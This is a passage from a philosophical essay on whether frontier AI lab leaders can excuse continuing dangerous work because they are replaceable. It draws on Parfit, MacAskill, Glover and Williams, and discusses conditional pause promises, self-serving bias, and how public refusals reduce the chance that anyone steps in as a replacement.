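Leaders can show which kind of person they are by promising to stop if all the others make the same promise. Parfit describes such promises as a way out of prisoner's dilemmas for people who can trust each other, but notes that getting everyone to join is hard in large groups. There are only about five frontier labs, and each could tell governments what it would accept even if antitrust law rules out a private deal. Parfit also thinks that anyone who could persuade a group to do something better ought to do so. This duty is much less demanding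 for a chief executive whose rivals reply to him within hours than it is for George.

### Believing what pays

Lab leaders who reject the excuse that they are replaceable may have to give up a powerful job and perhaps a fortune, so they have an incentive to accept it. If a leader would say that rivals are close behind whether or not they are, the claim is no evidence that it's true, though it may still be correct. An estimate of how close rivals are should come from someone who doesn't benefit from the answer.

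A biased leader may use replaceability to deny responsibility for harm but still take credit for benefits. MacAskill's charity worker can take credit for only one of the ten lives. By the same standard, a lab leader who says that others would have caused the harm should also say that others would have found the cures. But according to a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre about MacAskill's argument, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while harm they share with others feels less personal.

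A job can also change someone who took it for good reasons. MacAskill warns that people who enter lucrative professions to do good may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. Glover warns that a scientist who takes weapons work to do it slowly has to keep deceiving his employer, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. Zarkesh's account of how Anthropic came to see pushing ahead as desirable is closer to MacAskill's warning.

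MacAskill suggests that people protect themselves by announcing their intentions, so that changing them would be embarrassing, or by signing a legally binding deed. Anthropic announced its promise to pause but did not make it legally binding, and the prospect of embarrassment wasn't enough to make the company keep it.

### How the excuse makes itself true

The number of people willing to replace someone who refuses depends partly on how many people think refusing is pointless. Glover calls self-reinforcing effects like this "spirals". For example, when some people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop too.

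Suppose only five people could do a job, and one of them refuses. If each of the others has an independent 50% chance of accepting, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If public refusals lower each person's chance to 20%, the figure falls to 59%. At 10% it falls to 34%, so the claim that "someone else will do it" is probably false. But if 100 other people could do the job, a 10% chance for each would still make a replacement almost certain.

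Refusing to take part had the most effect when few people could build advanced AI. The founders who said in those years that it was coming anyway made that more likely by taking part. One resignation would do much less in 2026, although a refusal by several leaders at once could still have a large effect.

Williams thought George's decision would set no real precedent because George wasn't a public figure. Lab leaders are public figures, and their rivals listen to them. In a stag hunt, a leader who says that nobody can stop gives the others a reason to keep going. A leader who continues for now could just as consistently say "I would stop if they did," which would make a joint halt a little more likely.

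### Taking the job and doing it carefully

Replaceability can sometimes justify running a dangerous lab. The leader would have to be clearly safer than the likely replacement, by enough to outweigh any delay that refusing would cause and any better use of the leader's time. The leader would also have to be willing to stop if the other labs did. Some lab leaders may meet these conditions, but being replaceable isn't enough on its own.

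Being replaceable doesn't justify carelessness, because the argument for taking the job depends on being more careful than someone else. In the example with no gap between George and his colleague, George prevents 24 units of harm if his own work does 3 units a month. If he cuts corners and does 4, the total rises to 120, the same as if he had refused. Taking the job then no longer prevents any harm, even though his colleague would have done 5 units a month. If the post would have stayed empty for three months, this happens when George does 3.5.

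Rivals also can't override many of the decisions made inside a lab. If Amodei orders another month of testing at Anthropic, no competitor can cancel it. A competitor may release its model first, which is a real disadvantage of testing. But a leader who skips the testing for that reason has to show that the disadvantage outweighs the benefit of that particular month, and the fact that someone else would skip it doesn't show this.

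A leader can lose his advantage over his likely replacement through many small compromises, or because the likely replacement has become more careful. He therefore needs to keep comparing himself with that person for as long as he stays, preferably with help from people whose pay doesn't depend on the result.
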